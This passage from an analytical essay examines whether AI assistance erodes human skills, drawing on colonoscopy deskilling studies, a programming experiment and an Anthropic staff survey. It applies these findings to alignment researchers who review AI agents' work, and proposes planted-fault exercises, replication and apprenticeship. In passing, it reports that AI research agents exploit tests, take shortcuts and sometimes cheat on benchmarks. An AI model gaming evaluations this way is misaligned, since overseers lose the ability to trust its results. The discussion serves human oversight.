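The most direct evidence that experienced people lose a skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres for *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

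Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4%). The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may have become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without help. According to Rogelberg (2025), the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study and thought over-reliance was part of the cause. Doctors might recover faster from a lapse in attention than from a loss of ability, but the study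 can't show which occurred.

The study wasn't randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

The results with AI are also hard to interpret. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they found earlier without it. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with AI making up part of the loss, or busier clinics may have lowered both rates. The difference between the two rates could also be due to chance.

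Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The inexperienced doctors' polyp detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. In later examinations without AI, it was 36.3%, not significantly different from the starting rate. AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors' detection rate, either while they used it or afterwards.

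*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that compared more than 4,700 matched examinations over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at it, even when working without AI. The others neither improved nor declined. The study took place at a single centre and included no beginners, and some of the researchers had developed the AI. According to the editorial, the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is hard to reconcile with the Polish study, where every doctor was highly experienced.

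*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. If using AI steadily wore away a skill, three years should do more damage than three months, so the longer study counts against a general decline. A short-term drop in attention remains plausible. For alignment teams, this is weak evidence that experienced reviewers will lose their skills quickly, and it comes from a task much more repetitive than reviewing research.

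### Programmers learning with AI

The evidence about learning is stronger, because it includes a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write correct code for the whole task. Everyone had 35 minutes for two exercises, then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read Trio code and find errors in it, which are the skills needed to check AI-written code.

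The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the gap as 17%, and Anthropic's summary reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the practice that people without AI got from running into more errors and having to fix them alone. Using AI didn't save a significant amount of time on average, though four people without it failed to finish the second exercise.

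How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
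| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the average person without AI. This is evidence against the premise that people can learn the skills only by doing the work by hand. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Those who wanted to understand Trio may have asked better questions and might have scored well anyway.

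The writer Tom Smykowski argued that the experiment shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general (InfoQ, 2026). That limit is fair, but learning something new is what matters for junior researchers, and for senior ones whose agents use an unfamiliar method. InfoQ also describes a ten-week study by Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič of 32 students learning React, a tool for building websites. Students who used AI more to write and debug code tended to get lower grades, while using it for explanations had no significant negative effect. Weaker students may have needed more help with their code, which could explain the link between AI use and lower grades.

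The quiz came straight after the exercises, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would last. People had also been told to work as fast as they could, which discourages learning. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant. They expect agents to do more harm, because people who write their own questions to a chat assistant at least have to think about the task.

### Anthropic's staff on supervising Claude

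*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes what people who already supervise AI think is happening to their skills. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

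The report calls one of the staff's concerns the "paradox of supervision": people need coding skills to supervise Claude, and relying on Claude may weaken those skills. One employee worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely. Another said that debugging by hand used to involve reading documentation and code that didn't help solve the problem but did teach you how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, the employee explained, so you learn less about the rest of the system.

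A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever and dangerous, like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. It took experience to see the danger. A senior engineer felt safe using AI because they usually knew what the answer should look like, but said engineers earlier in their careers would need to make a deliberate effort to keep learning.

Other employees disagreed. One said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another admitted that their skills were declining but thought they could recover them if necessary. A third questioned the idea of getting rusty, because it assumes that people will one day go back to writing code as they used to.

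Anthropic asked staff for their opinions and didn't test their skills. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose sharply during 2026, after the survey, so staff probably have fewer chances to practise now than they did then.

Work done with AI doesn't always displace an equal amount of human practice. Staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done without it, and some were working in areas they would once have avoided. They may be losing depth in one area while gaining some knowledge of several others. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers a broader Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users. About half of them said AI could handle 30% or more of their tasks, a lower share than the headline gives. This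 measures how much work people think AI could take over, which may differ from how much practice they have lost.

### Which alignment skills depend on hands-on work

None of these experiments tested alignment researchers, but they suggest which of the six skills are most at risk, given what each skill requires and what practice researchers still get once agents run their experiments.

| Skill | What experiments done by hand can teach | Practice that remains |
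|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | How a measurement goes wrong in use | Designing tests and seeing how agents exploit them |
| Steering | What a failing approach looks like early on | Watching more runs than before |
| Research judgement | Which plausible ideas don't work | Seeing far more ideas tried |
| Catching errors | What a broken run or misread transcript looks like | Reviewing agents' work |
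| Calibrating trust | How often a convincing result falls apart | Checking claims and recording which hold up |
| Weighing a body of evidence | How methods fail, and so which studies share a weakness | Very little, since feedback on a verdict is slow or absent |

The ability to catch errors seems most at risk. Programmers who used AI fell furthest behind in debugging, and a reviewer who has never had to find out why a training run failed may not know where to look. Reviewing gives some practice, but mostly with sound work. At the rate of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed, someone who reviewed 100 methods would see only two or three cases of it.

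Directing agents could improve research judgement. A researcher who does experiments by hand might see a handful of results in a year, while a team of agents can produce dozens in a few days. To learn from them, the researcher would have to predict which methods will work before seeing the scores, then investigate the results that surprised them. Someone who only reads the top scores will mostly learn what worked on that benchmark.

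Running experiments has never been a very good way to learn to weigh a body of evidence, because researchers rarely find out whether an overall verdict was right. But weighing evidence also requires knowing how individual methods fail, and people have mostly learned that from their own failed experiments.

### What happens to junior posts

Junior researchers often learn by carrying out a senior colleague's idea. They write the code, find out why it doesn't work and discuss the results. Agents are already good at producing the useful output of this work, and they cost far less per hour than a researcher. A team that judges a junior post only by its output therefore has little reason to keep it.

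Africa's advice to fund good taste instead of implementation makes sense for researchers who already have good taste. But if people develop taste by implementing ideas, the policy would reduce the number who have it later.

The damage would take years to appear. Suppose a field has 100 experienced reviewers, 10% of them leave each year, and ten newly trained people replace them. Training takes four years. If the field stops hiring juniors today, people already in training will keep the number at 100 for four years, and it will fall to 90 in the fifth. Even if the field notices at once and starts hiring again, the number will drop to about 66 before the first new recruits are ready.

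How much this matters depends on how long the field will need human reviewers. If most alignment work happens in a short critical period that begins soon, nearly everyone who will supervise it is already trained, and the priority is to keep them in practice. If people still have to check AI research in ten years, cutting junior posts now would be a serious mistake. Uncertainty about which will happen is a reason to keep some training posts even when agents could do the same work for less.

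### Regular manual work

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Similarly, some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally choose not to use Claude on a task they know it can do. One said this helped them stay sharp, but neither source measured whether such practice works.

In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unassisted detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, doing almost half the work by hand wasn't enough to prevent it. The study had no comparison group that used AI every day, so it can't show whether the manual work reduced the harm. The manual work may also have lacked the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out right away.

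People may not follow a rule against using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group who were supposed to work without AI used it. After clearer warnings in a second pilot, about 25% of people still did. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. Researchers who want to keep their skills have more reason to comply than paid online workers, but they may still use AI to meet deadlines.

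An alignment team could choose which tasks to do without AI based on what people would learn from them. Debugging a failed run would probably be more useful than writing a routine data-loading script, since agents do routine work well and reviewers need to recognise failures.

### Planted errors

A team could use planted faults to train reviewers as well as to test them. Reviewers would see more errors than they see in ordinary work, and would learn afterwards which ones they missed.

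Bainbridge warned that if a plant artificially raised its computer's failure rate, operators would stop trusting the computer. Suppose 2 of 100 research reports are faulty and a team secretly adds ten more reports with planted faults. About 11% of the reports the reviewer sees will then be faulty, instead of 2%, and a reviewer who adjusts to the higher rate may reject too much sound work.

The team could avoid this by keeping the exercise separate from real reviews and stating the true error rate. Reviewers would then know they were being tested and might pay more attention than usual. The exercise would still teach them what faults look like, but it wouldn't show how alert they are on an ordinary day.

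Bainbridge also pointed out that trainers can use simulation to prepare operators for rare faults they know about, but not for faults that nobody has seen. For unseen faults, she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. A collection of past false results would therefore be a good start for training an alignment team's reviewers, provided that they also practise on cases where the cause isn't on any list of known causes.

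### Replication as training

A junior researcher could reproduce an agent's experiment from its written report, without seeing the agent's code or asking AI to write any. They would run into the errors that the agent had already dealt with, and could then compare their result with the original. If the results differed, the team would also learn something about the agent's work.

The programming experiment supports this indirectly, since people who had to fix their own errors learned more. It also suggests that replication can sometimes include AI. For example, a junior researcher might ask AI to explain a concept but not to repair the code. Nobody has compared these forms of training in alignment research.

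Settled disputes would make good exercises because the trainer already knows what experts found. A chemistry student could analyse the A-Lab's published X-ray graphs, decide whether each target was present, and then read what the critics and the laboratory's own team concluded. An alignment student could look for the shortcuts that agents took in the weak-to-strong experiment, and then read about them. Cases where experts still disagree would also be useful, because the student would have to explain what further evidence could settle the disagreement.

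Replication takes far longer than reading a report, so a team can't replicate every result. It would make most sense for results the team wanted to check thoroughly anyway, such as those for a method it might apply to a model intended for release.

### Apprenticeship

Apprenticeship is an obvious way to pass on tacit knowledge, because experts can demonstrate things they can't write down. Maffettone and colleagues recommend thesis projects and internships in self-driving laboratories, and Canty and colleagues note that building components in-house can serve as training. Neither paper measures what students learn this way. Maffettone and colleagues suggest asking successful students which parts of their education helped, but acknowledge that this invites confirmation bias. Interviewing people who left the field would help correct for that bias.

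AI may already be weakening this kind of training. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but added that they got better answers and learned faster. If juniors mainly need facts, they may be better off asking Claude. But a colleague who hears the question can also notice that the junior has misunderstood the problem, or mention a similar experiment that failed. Claude can help with misunderstandings too, but it has no access to failures that nobody wrote down.

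A senior reviewer could preserve some of this by examining an agent's result with a junior colleague. Each would first list what they would check, and then the two would compare lists. The senior reviewer would have to explain, for example, why a curve looked suspicious, and the junior colleague would see a judgement made before anyone knew whether it was right.

### Finding out whether skills are declining

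A team that adopts any of these remedies should measure whether it works. It could periodically have reviewers search reports for planted faults without AI help, and record the share they find. A decline would be hard to detect in one person, because someone who finds 14 of 20 faults one year and 11 of 20 the next may just have been unlucky.

Budzyń and colleagues had the same difficulty, because their 1,443 examinations included too few from each doctor to say reliably whose performance had changed. A team would need about 350 planted faults in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share that reviewers catch. Few alignment teams could prepare that many, so several organisations would have to share a set of test reports and pool their results. They would also need to start soon, while reviewers who learned the work without agents can still provide a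 baseline.
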